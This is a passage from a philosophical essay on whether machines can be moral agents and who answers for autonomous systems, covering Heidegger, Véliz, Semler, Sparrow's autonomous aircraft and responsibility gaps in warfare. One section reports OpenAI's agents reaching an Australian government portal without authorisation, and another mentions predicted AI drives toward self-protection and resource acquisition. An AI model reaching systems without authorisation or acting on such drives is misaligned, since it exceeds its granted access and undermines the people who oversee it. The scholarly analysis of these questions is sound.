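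Haugeland counted institutions as Dasein in his 1982 paper, so a Heideggerian who follows that paper could also reply that a company might be responsible because it is itself a case of Dasein. But if a company can be a case of Dasein, then Dasein need not have one living body or one stream of experience, and it becomes much harder to explain why no machine could be a case of it.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

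List's argument concerns what machines could be. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also ask what present systems are. They distinguish three kinds of agency, and they credit present systems with much less than Floridi and Sanders do.

*Basic agency* is the ability to pursue goals while responding to one's surroundings. Their example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from danger. They borrow the conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability but interpret them more strictly, requiring an agent to pursue goals of its own. They conclude that present AI systems lack even basic agency, because these systems stay within objectives their designers gave them.

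*Autonomous agency* requires an agent to set its own goals, have a real choice and be able to revise its values. Having options isn't always enough for a real choice. Formosa and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They think an AI system resembles a person who grew up under severe oppression, since others imposed its "values" on it and it can't critically revise them. They deny that a language model could have any self-respect, even if it produces the sentence "I respect myself".

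They use *moral agency* to mean the kind of agency that makes an agent responsible. They take the standard view of it from Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. On that view, moral agency requires the ability to deliberate rationally and an adequate grasp of moral concepts, and both require consciousness.

Whether present systems qualify depends heavily on what counts as a goal of one's own. A bacterium didn't choose to seek food, and its behaviour is in many ways more rigid than that of a language model, which can take on a new task halfway through a conversation and change its approach when the user objects. But the bacterium has a life to maintain, which was Jonas's point about metabolism. Formosa and colleagues would do better to base their argument on this than on the claim that AI systems are rigid.

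They don't rule out that a future system could have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious. It would have to identify the moral considerations in a complicated situation, weigh conflicting principles and reach a well-grounded decision, across a wide variety of new cases. It might also need a body, or at least some way to sense and respond to its surroundings. They think the most promising design is a hybrid that learns from examples while general moral principles guide its training.

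Formosa and colleagues explore this possibility without arguing for it, and they admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate. Their two conclusions are also in some tension. If present systems lack basic agency because their goals aren't their own, better moral reasoning wouldn't give them that agency, since a system could weigh principles superbly and still do so only because its designers wanted it to.

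Their most original suggestion is that such a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. It could have duties to people without their having any duties to it, because nothing could go well or badly for a machine that isn't conscious. This idea is less strange if a machine can deliberate without feeling anything, though Floridi and Sanders had dismissed agents that aren't patients as unrealistic.

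### Agency by degrees

If agency comes in several kinds, a machine may be something between a moral agent and a mere tool. *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2024) defends a gradual view of agency that covers animals, people, groups and some machines. Misselhorn ranks agents by their intelligence and autonomy, and by autonomy she means only how well they operate without outside intervention. A chess program is an agent on this view. Its programmers didn't choose its moves and couldn't have, since it plays far better than they do.

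A machine becomes a functional moral agent when it recognises morally relevant features as such and responds to them appropriately. Misselhorn places such a machine between Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and a truly moral person, who is honest out of duty. The machine has no profit to make and no will that could act out of duty. It does the right thing because it has processed moral information. Misselhorn denies that it is responsible for what it does, and she thinks that agency without responsibility is what distinguishes AI systems.

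She gives the example of a chatbot that recognises when a user is having a mental crisis and offers help. She argues that if humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last human alive, though, would still be a full moral agent.

A Heideggerian should find Misselhorn's view easy to accept. If the chatbot's agency depends on people, the chatbot is equipment like Heidegger's hammer, which is a hammer only because people build things. Misselhorn therefore applies the word "agent" to machines while keeping much of Heidegger's distinction between people and equipment.

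### Children, dogs and weapons

On the gradual view, machines can be compared to children or animals, which can act on their own but aren't responsible in the way adults are. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an essay on one version, in which John Sullins compares an intelligent machine to a trained service dog without fully endorsing the comparison.

Roden-Bow used the comparison with child soldiers to reject the idea that an autonomous weapon is a limited agent of this kind. But people are horrified by child soldiers mainly because of what happens to the children as moral *patients*, who are frightened, injured and deprived of their childhood. If a machine could be a limited agent without being a patient, as Formosa and colleagues suggest, sending it into battle wouldn't wrong it. For the comparison to work, Roden-Bow would have to show that limited agents always have rights.

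He also argues that a weapon isn't even partly self-directed if its first algorithms came from people. Misselhorn's chess program is a good reply, because people wrote it too but don't direct its play.

A better objection to the comparison is that machines don't lie on a single scale between dogs and adults. A guide dog may be devoted to its owner, but it can't discuss whether it was right to block her path. A language model can discuss this at length, though perhaps nothing matters to it. Averaging its ability to discuss right and wrong with how much it cares, if it cares at all, wouldn't help us decide whether to blame it.

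Children are different again because they are still becoming fully responsible. When a father asks his four-year-old why she hit her brother, he is teaching her to give reasons for what she does, though he doesn't expect much of an answer yet. People hold a fourteen-year-old partly responsible because she already has some of what makes an adult responsible. A machine could be partly responsible in the same way only if it had some of this too, and Misselhorn's degrees of intelligence and autonomy don't show that it has any.

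### Verdicts on the surrender case

Sparrow's aircraft knew that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway. The accounts give different verdicts on it:

| Account | Is the aircraft a moral agent? | Would blaming it be fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, if it learns from experience | No |
| List | Possibly, if it is capable of moral reasoning as well as pursuing goals | Yes, if it qualifies |
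| Courtenage | Only if its design left it enough freedom | Yes, if it qualifies |
| Formosa and colleagues | No, if it is like present systems; a more advanced one might be, in a limited sense | Left open |
| Misselhorn | At most in a functional sense | No |
| Roden-Bow | No | No |

For Floridi and Sanders, the aircraft's motives make no difference. The relevant observable might be the number of surrendering soldiers it attacks, with a tolerance of zero, which the aircraft exceeds.

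On the other accounts, the aircraft's reasons matter more. If it bombed the soldiers to test its weapons, it may only have been pursuing an aim that its designers gave it, and Courtenage would probably excuse it. The excuse would be much weaker if it wanted revenge for other robots, a desire nobody had designed into it. Misselhorn would ask how it reached its decision. An aircraft that only calculated the burden of guarding prisoners would not have been processing moral information. One that registered the surrender as a reason to hold fire, but misjudged its weight, might be a functional moral agent that had malfunctioned.

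List's account could lead most directly to blame, but only if the aircraft could make moral judgements and act on them. He doesn't assume that autonomous systems will be able to. He proposes that regulators allow them in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, given the technical difficulties.

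### What a Heideggerian can accept

A Heideggerian can accept most of this without giving up the conclusion. They can say that the aircraft was the source of a terrible evil and that the air force should ground it. They can agree that it had goals in List's sense, that it was more autonomous than a missile, and that a better version might reliably spare people who surrender. These concessions do not imply that the soldiers' families could fittingly resent the aircraft or demand that it justify itself.

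Heideggerians can't accept that an aircraft organised like a responsible company would therefore be responsible. They will probably say that a company is answerable only because there are people in it who are. That is plausible, but they then have to explain what those people contribute. If a director matters because she can hear a complaint, see that it is justified and get the company to stop dumping waste, a machine could conceivably do the same. If she matters because she exists as Dasein, Heideggerians still have to explain why only such a being can answer for anything, and the company example doesn't explain that.

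## Arguments against machine moral agency that do not need Heidegger

Someone who finds Heidegger unconvincing may still doubt that a machine could be a moral agent. Perhaps machines feel nothing, or ethics is too personal for them, or the fact that somebody built them for a purpose disqualifies them. (There are technical arguments too. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, objects that nobody can guarantee that a computer will reach a decision on every moral question, but nobody can guarantee this about people either.)

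### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves the same way but has no experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises afterwards, but has never felt remorse or anything else. Carissa Véliz thinks algorithms are a little like this, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail. She argues that neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents, because they aren't sentient, which requires at a minimum the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

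Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be answerable to others, so it must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Something is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent and the agent understands why it is morally significant.
3. Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, and such a being can't understand what it is to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

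Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the man's aching arms are an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea how they feel. She has similar doubts about a perfect zombie that steps off a woman's foot when told it hurts.

She also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she thinks only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If "adequately" means giving good answers, her claim is hard to believe now that people often rate a language model's moral advice above a columnist's. If it means responding for the right reasons, Moor can keep the category of explicit ethical agents for machines that give good answers without responding for those reasons.

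One objection to Véliz is that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She replies that an algorithm can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, but that rule fails when a child needs a vaccination, and no list of exceptions will cover every case. This argument resembles Dreyfus's regress and, like it, applies best to systems that follow written rules. She worries even more that blaming algorithms will let the people who built and used them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it isn't evidence about whether it is one.

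Another objection is that present machines lack moral agency only because they are not intelligent enough. Véliz answers that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She also doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no remorse. Psychopaths do feel pain, though possibly less than other people, so she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency and allows that moral emotions may be necessary too.

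### People who feel no pain

The third step of this argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about what matters to a being. People born unable to feel physical pain provide a test of the claim about knowledge.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared patients who have this condition with people who feel pain normally. When researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain much as the others did. They were also about as likely to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their ratings were lower and more variable, and the videos upset them less. Among the patients, but not the other participants, pain ratings were closely related to emotional empathy.

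Brain scans suggest how the patients may do this. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, earlier research found that two areas that are active when most people feel pain also respond in these patients when they see someone else in pain. Areas at the front of the brain respond too, possibly because the patients are working out the other person's point of view.

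People can know a great deal about pain, and sympathise with those who feel it, without having felt it themselves. If a man who had never felt pain deliberately slammed a car door on a child's hand, nobody would accept as an excuse that he didn't know how it felt.

Véliz can accept this. She says that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, and that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The patients can still be lonely, frightened or delighted, so they are nothing like zombies. The study gives her some support, since the patients may have relied on other feelings to make up for the missing one. But it offers little evidence about what a being that had never felt anything would understand.

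### Wanting without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) asks us to imagine a robot that has every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why an act is wrong.

The robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks people use this same concept when they think about someone else's pain. For example, we can understand that hurting an octopus is wrong, although we can't imagine being one. And a woman doesn't understand what depression is like just because she has sometimes been sad. Semler infers that people's understanding of others' suffering doesn't come from extrapolating from their own.

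Everyone in these examples has felt something, as Semler admits, and no known being understands morality without any experience. Semler asks defenders of the consciousness condition to explain what a little experience would add. One answer is that it teaches us how bad pain is. Without experience, a robot might know that people much prefer a pinprick to a burn, but not why they care so much. But it could still tell that it shouldn't burn anyone, so it is hard to see why this gap would excuse it for burning someone.

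The claim that nothing matters to a being without feelings is harder to answer. Semler relies on a common view that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A lecturer can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. In the same sense, an unconscious robot could want other people to be well off.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz also thinks this word is misleading, because human drives move people through their feelings, and nothing like that happens in the machine.

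People can act for moral reasons without feeling moved by them at the time. A severely depressed father may feel nothing for weeks and still get up every night to feed his baby because she is hungry. Véliz could reply that the baby matters to him because he has felt things before. The example of the lecturer's desire has a similar limitation, since she has presumably enjoyed teaching or minded doing it badly. We can't learn from either case whether something could matter to a being that had never felt anything.

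Semler has shown that a robot could have desires in one defensible sense of the word. But a chess program might want to win in this sense, and few people think that winning matters to it. The disagreement therefore closely resembles the one over Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn, except that Véliz explains giving a damn in terms of feeling rather than Dasein's concern with its own existence.

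### How anyone would know

Himma's condition is broader than Véliz's because he requires consciousness of some kind, not specifically pleasure or pain. On his view, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious, so his argument doesn't by itself rule machines out.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people are good at telling who is a moral agent but don't know who is conscious.

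One reply is that people have good reason to believe that other people are conscious. Another is that a condition can be genuine even if nobody can check it. For example, whether a killing was murder depends partly on what the killer intended, even if he died without telling anyone. To answer these replies, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain.

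But this restriction removes most of the argument's force. We can deny that dogs are moral agents without knowing what they experience, because dogs fail other conditions, such as being able to justify what they do. Nobody has yet had to judge a non-human that met all the other conditions, so our success in judging dogs doesn't show that consciousness would be irrelevant in such a case.

As the case of LaMDA suggests, a language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has any. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long proposed examining how systems work instead, and listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

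Their list rests on the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Véliz suspects that feeling may require a biological body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement and skin that gets goose bumps. She could therefore doubt that a machine feels anything even if it had every feature on the list.

People might also care about consciousness for reasons other than agency. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that even if unconscious machines were moral agents, there would be reason to require humans to make certain decisions, because the machines would lack feeling and have a different moral status from ours.

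### Adam and the app

Robert Sparrow's later argument starts from the nature of ethics rather than from what machines lack. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, an only child whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that researchers have trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

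Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Neither is being shallow, because anyone competent could do the sum or diagnose the engine for them, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him in this way. If he regrets it later, his remorse will be about what *he* did, however good the app's advice was.

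Sparrow takes this idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who also argued that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to decide whether to end her own mother's treatment might help Adam a great deal by saying something that would be banal printed on a tea towel. She has *moral authority* because she has lived through something similar and can stand behind what she says. According to Sparrow, machines have no such lives and lack the faces and bodies by which we judge whether people mean what they say. He argues that we therefore can't tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and concludes that machines can be neither.

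Much of this sounds like Heidegger. Nobody can take Adam's decision from him, just as nobody can take over another person's death. By doing whatever a panel of experts would advise, he comes close to drifting with the "they". But Sparrow relies on Gaita and Wittgenstein, and his account differs from Heidegger's where it matters most for machines. For Sparrow, remorse responds to a particular wrong, whereas Heidegger's being-guilty comes before any wrong. Moral authority, on Sparrow's account, depends on how a person has lived and how others see her, while Heidegger's call of conscience is silent and comes from oneself.

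The story about Adam shows less about machines than it seems to, because a panel of human ethicists, all of them moral agents, couldn't relieve him of the decision either. Moral agency also doesn't require moral authority. A glib nineteen-year-old may have nothing useful to say about death, but he is still responsible for how he treats his dying grandmother.

Sparrow's argument about remorse is more relevant. He thinks a machine's decisions wouldn't be decisions *for the machine*, because we can't make sense of its feeling remorse for them. To do so, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it, and to tell its real remorse from pretence. We usually see remorse in other people's faces and have no reason to doubt it, but he says no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about what is going on inside it.

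He may overstate how much our belief in someone's remorse depends on seeing their face. Suppose a prisoner writes to the widow of the man he killed, and over ten years he gradually stops making excuses. She might come to believe in his remorse without ever seeing him. Knowing that he is human helps persuade her, but so do the letters. A chatbot that forgets every conversation couldn't build a record like that, though a machine with a lasting memory might.

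To persuade Sparrow, a machine would need an expressive body and a place alongside us in daily life that together gave it the moral reality of a person. He struggles to imagine this, and suspects that it would then be unclear whether the thing was still a machine. But if "machine" means something that people manufactured, it would clearly still be one. If "machine" means something without a moral life of its own, then by definition no machine can be moral, and we learn nothing about what engineers could build.

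### Made for a purpose

Roden-Bow's "technological first cause" can't excuse a machine just by being external to it, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. For the excuse to hold, programming must differ from genes and upbringing in some other way. One possibility is that somebody intended the machine to turn out as it did, whereas nobody designs a child's character in such detail.

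Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, its history would deprive it of the autonomy it needs to be responsible. In their view, an engineered agent resembles a person who has been manipulated.

They drew on the American philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagined two philosophers called Ann and Beth. Ann is devoted to her work and Beth is more easy-going. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed so that she acquires Ann's values. The next day Beth works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. The two women now have the same values, but only Ann's seem to be her own. This suggests that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they became the way they are.

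But Beth already had values, which the brainwashing overrode. A new robot has no earlier values to override, so in this respect it is more like a newborn baby than like Beth.

Another of Mele's examples is closer to the robot's situation. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks about what to do and does what she planned.

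If the same atoms had come together by chance instead of by Diana's plan, Ernie's childhood, thoughts and decision would have been exactly the same. It would be odd if he were to blame in one case but not in the other. So either Diana's plan doesn't excuse him, or nobody in such a world is responsible for anything, and neither conclusion treats machines as a special case.

One could say that an agent's responsibility depends on how much its designer controls. Diana controls everything Ernie does, while parents who start their daughter on the violin at three control rather little. Engineers are usually in between, since they often can't predict what a language model they have trained will say. If a designer's control excuses an agent, machines will have a better or worse excuse depending on how their makers designed them, and some human beings will have one too.

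Suppose a man raises his nephew from birth to assassinate a political rival. The nephew then spends ten years abroad among people who would be horrified by the plan, returns home and kills the rival. His upbringing may make him less blameworthy than most assassins, but he had plenty of opportunity to reconsider, and this seems to matter more than whether somebody planned his character. With Sparrow's aircraft, we would want to know whether it could ever have questioned what its makers wanted from it. Its makers might have designed it so that it could.

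Gudmunsen thinks that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they aren't autonomous, though some kinds of design might avoid the problem. In the thesis, Gudmunsen recommends letting artificial agents evolve. If programmers picked the survivors in each generation for their obedience, they would still be designing the agents, only slowly. But if survival depended only on how the agents coped with their surroundings and each other, nobody would have chosen their values. Somebody would still have switched on the computer, but that would have little relevance to what a distant descendant of the first agents does.

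### What would count as proof

Véliz accepts that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but she says this would be because they were sentient, not because they were good at computing. To accept a robot as a moral agent, she would need evidence that it had feelings, and probably moral emotions too. Sparrow would need to see the machine live among people until its remorse was no more doubtful than a person's. Hakli and Mäkelä would need to know how the machine acquired its values, which we couldn't learn from its present behaviour, however good that was.

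A machine could pass one of these tests and fail another. Engineers could conceivably build a robot that suffers from the moment they switch it on, even though they chose all its values and it has no past to take responsibility for. An artificial creature might evolve values that nobody chose, yet never feel anything. Each test gives us a reason to doubt that today's chatbots are moral agents, but none of them proves that machines can never pass it.

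Imagine a robot that can feel pain and whose ancestors evolved without anyone selecting their values. It has lived in a fishing village for twenty years. One night, when it was supposed to be watching the harbour, it wandered off to look at something more interesting, and a young man drowned. It has visited his mother every week since, and the neighbours no longer doubt that it is sorry. Véliz, Sparrow, and Hakli and Mäkelä would have few objections left to calling this robot a moral agent. A Heideggerian could still deny that it is Dasein, but would then have to explain why the mother would be mistaken to blame it.

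## Who answers for what an autonomous system does

If no machine is a moral agent, nobody can fairly blame the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers. The soldiers' families will still want to know whom they can blame, and some philosophers think the answer may be nobody. A *responsibility gap* arises when an autonomous system causes harm and it seems that no person can fairly be blamed for it.

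### Machines that go on learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which introduced the term, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as its manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle is normally to blame, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. Matthias explains this rule by control. The operator can decide what to do with the machine because he knows from the instructions what it will do.

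Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit the rule. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses and stores an estimate of how hard each kind was to cross. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on data it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift company couldn't have predicted this. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers can't eliminate them all.

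He thought society couldn't do without such machines and would have to deal with the gap in its morality and its laws.

But it isn't always a problem when nobody is to blame. Matthias also describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled rover in a sandstorm because the picture is poor and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for that, and society bears the cost. It is hard to see why losing the learning rover is any more troubling.

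People can also be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. A brewery that sends out a lorry with worn brakes doesn't know whom the lorry will hit. Matthias accepts something like this in a note, saying that the lift company might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. So when nobody could predict what a machine would do, there is a gap in responsibility only if nobody was at fault for taking the risk.

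### The programmer, the commander and the aircraft

The bombing is harder to dismiss as an accident because the aircraft had detected that the soldiers were surrendering. Sparrow also thinks war is a special case, because nobody can fight one justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, killing enemies when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He considers three candidates for who could be responsible.

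The first is the programmer. Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the air force took on the risk by using it. An aircraft that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

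Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range shelling accepts that some shells will miss their target, and he answers for those too. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning works for existing weapons. But an aircraft that really chooses its own targets differs from an inaccurate gun, and he argues that once a weapon is autonomous enough, it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for choices that his orders didn't determine.

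The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself, but Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. The air force could restrain or destroy the aircraft, or dock its wages if it earned any. Sparrow says this would be punishment only if the aircraft suffered in such a way that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Air forces also want such aircraft so that they don't have to risk their soldiers, and an aircraft that could suffer like this would defeat that purpose because it would itself be a soldier.

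Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical because it would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that his commander doesn't control but isn't responsible for them as an adult would be. Unlike Roden-Bow's comparison, this one doesn't depend on whether robots have rights. But it doesn't obviously support his conclusion. If a commander gives a ten-year-old a rifle and the boy shoots a farmer, most people will blame the commander, all the more because the boy is too young to be held responsible.

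The comparison with parents has the same weakness. Parents stop answering for their grown-up children because the children now answer for themselves. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. So if Heideggerians are right that the aircraft isn't a moral agent, it can't be blamed for the decision. But the officer can't say that someone else made it, and the other people who might be to blame are harder to excuse too.

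It doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose the aircraft had handled ten thousand simulated surrenders without a mistake, independent inspectors had approved it, and the officer had no reason to expect trouble. He would not be much like the man with the dog. Even if he had been a little careless, he would be to blame only for carelessness, which is far less serious than deliberately killing people who have surrendered. The families could reasonably feel that nobody was answering for the killings themselves.

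### Assigning responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a conflict. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility beforehand for whatever a robot does.

Suppose a general signs such an undertaking for the aircraft. She then has a strong reason to ask how the engineers tested it, and the families will know whom to take to court. But her signature can't make her guilty of the bombing. A father who guarantees his son's loan has to repay the bank if the son gambles the money away, but the father hasn't gambled. The general would likewise be liable, but she would be to blame only if she shouldn't have signed.

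This may be enough for Sparrow. When he explains what we owe our enemies, he asks for somebody who accepts responsibility for killing them, as the general has, or whom others could hold responsible. If Sparrow wants someone who is actually guilty, he is asking for more than this, and there isn't always such a person in ordinary wars. He admits that accidents happen in war for which nobody is to blame.

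In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who answers for what the aircraft does. One officer might answer for approving it, another for deciding where it could fly, and another for launching it that morning. This is sensible, but if enough people are involved, each person's share may be very small. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, point out that diffused responsibility was common in colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Sharing responsibility is therefore safe only if someone near the top also answers for the whole operation.

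Having a person approve every attack might not solve the problem either. In a later reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Schwarz and Renic describe a targeting system in which people may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Someone with so little time, and little to go on except the machine's output, doesn't have much control over who dies, so blaming her for a mistake might be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's officer.

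Roden-Bow gives the simpler answer that the culprits are the people who programmed or deployed the weapon, or ordered others to do so. They don't select the target, but their earlier decisions lead to the killing. This fits his view of programming as a "first cause", but he doesn't discuss Sparrow's reasons for excusing the same people.

A person also isn't to blame for a death just because their decision led to it. An engineer who improved the aircraft's fuel gauge ten years before the war made a decision that helped it reach the soldiers, but nobody would call him a war criminal. Roden-Bow is right to blame people who knew the risk, or should have known it, and could have done something about it. But once he adds this condition, he can't guarantee that someone will be to blame in every case.

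### A company executive before a hearing

In 2026 OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal without authorisation, and a company executive answered for it at a parliamentary hearing. Answering at a hearing means explaining what happened and what the company will do about it. An executive can do this without being personally to blame, and parliaments can demand it without first working out who, if anyone, was at fault. So there was somebody to question even if there was a responsibility gap in the sense that concerns Matthias and Sparrow.

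The hearing doesn't show that the agents weren't moral agents. If a bank's employees had got into the same portal, a parliament might well have questioned one of the bank's executives, even though the employees would certainly have been moral agents.

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr worries that people will stop asking companies to answer for what their AI systems do. He thinks it is a dangerous mistake to treat AI as a moral agent, because people then forget that it is a tool and that its makers have their own interests, often commercial ones. The more people humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can escape responsibility. He thinks everyday vocabulary encourages this, as when people say that a chatbot "hallucinates" or call it a companion.

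This worry, like Véliz's about algorithms, is a good reason for a policy but not evidence about what the systems are. A government could require companies to answer for what their systems do, and officials could avoid saying "the AI decided" to refuse somebody a pension.

Calling a machine a moral agent also needn't excuse its makers. When a sergeant orders a private to shoot a prisoner and the private does it, both are to blame. If OpenAI's agents had been moral agents, the company could still be to blame if it had trained or supervised them badly.

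Makers can escape blame just as easily by insisting that a machine is *only* a tool. Matthias's lift company says that the lift learned from its surroundings and that nobody could have predicted what it would do. It never claims that the lift is a moral agent. Lawmakers could deal with both excuses by making the company answer for the lift either way, without settling whether machines can be moral agents.

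### Heidegger on technology

Roden-Bow's second objection to autonomous weapons concerns the people they kill. He argues that these deaths would be inauthentic, and therefore unethical, even if the weapons never made a mistake and harmed only those whom soldiers may legitimately kill.

For this he draws on Heidegger's later work, especially the essay "The Question Concerning Technology". Heidegger thought technology was first of all a way in which things appear to people, or, as Thomson puts it, a "mode of ontological disclosure" that belongs to a particular period of history. Heidegger thought the usual view of technology, as a collection of tools that are good or bad depending on how we use them, missed what matters most. In the technological age, he argued, everything appears as a resource. For example, a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine turns the river into a supply of power that people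 can call on when they need it. He called this way of encountering the world "enframing", and the things that appear in it "standing reserve", meaning stock ready for use.

People can become stock too. In "The Danger", a 1949 lecture in Bremen, Heidegger spoke of hundreds of thousands who die in masses. He asked whether they really die, and answered that they perish: "They become pieces of inventory of a standing reserve for the fabrication of corpses."

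This passage about the death camps has been controversial ever since, partly because Heidegger should have said millions and partly because he said nothing about his own support for the regime that did the killing. Roden-Bow mentions both reasons but still thinks Heidegger had an important point about dignity in death.

The passage also has a philosophical problem. In *Being and Time*, oaks and dogs perish but people don't. If the victims only perished, their murderers changed what kind of beings they were. That is very hard to accept, because a woman in a camp who gave her bread to her sister, knowing she would probably be dead within a week, was clearly living toward her death.

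The passage is more believable as a description of how the murderers treated people. They treated their victims as stock, which was monstrous because the victims were not stock. But on that reading, the wrong lies in what the murderers did, and the victims' deaths need not have been inauthentic.

### Can a weapon make a death inauthentic?

Roden-Bow's objection can be set out like this:

1. A person's death is their own, and whether it is authentic is central to whether their whole existence is.
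2. Treating people as a resource takes away the possibility of an authentic death.
3. Autonomous weapons treat their targets as a resource to dispose of, "without even a nod from another human being".
4. So the deaths they cause are inauthentic, and therefore unethical.

The second step is doubtful for the same reason as the passage from 1949. In *Being and Time*, authenticity depends on how someone faces their own existence, and nobody else can do that for them. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills two soldiers in the same trench. One had thought hard about his life and written to his estranged son, and the other had always assumed that only other people get killed. They still differ in how they faced their own existence, even though the same weapon killed them. A human enemy who looked the second soldier in the eye before shooting him wouldn't have made his death any more authentic.

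The last step treats "inauthentic" as a moral criticism. Roden-Bow equates authentic with ethical "for our purposes" but doesn't defend this, and Heidegger denied that the distinction was moral.

The objection is better without the word "authentic". Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argued that people facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is only a machine on the other side. A man who begs a soldier for his life may still be killed, but he is at least asking someone who could decide to spare him.

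### Artillery and mines

Suppose a gun crew shells a crossroads twenty kilometres away because enemy lorries sometimes use it. The gunners can't see who is there, so they can't spare a driver who begs for mercy. A landmine is worse, since the person who laid it may have been dead for years when a child treads on it. If autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody sees the victim or can show mercy, much ordinary warfare is wrong too. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a similar point against a later argument by Sparrow, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. It calls the supposed difference between them and widely accepted weapons "illusory".

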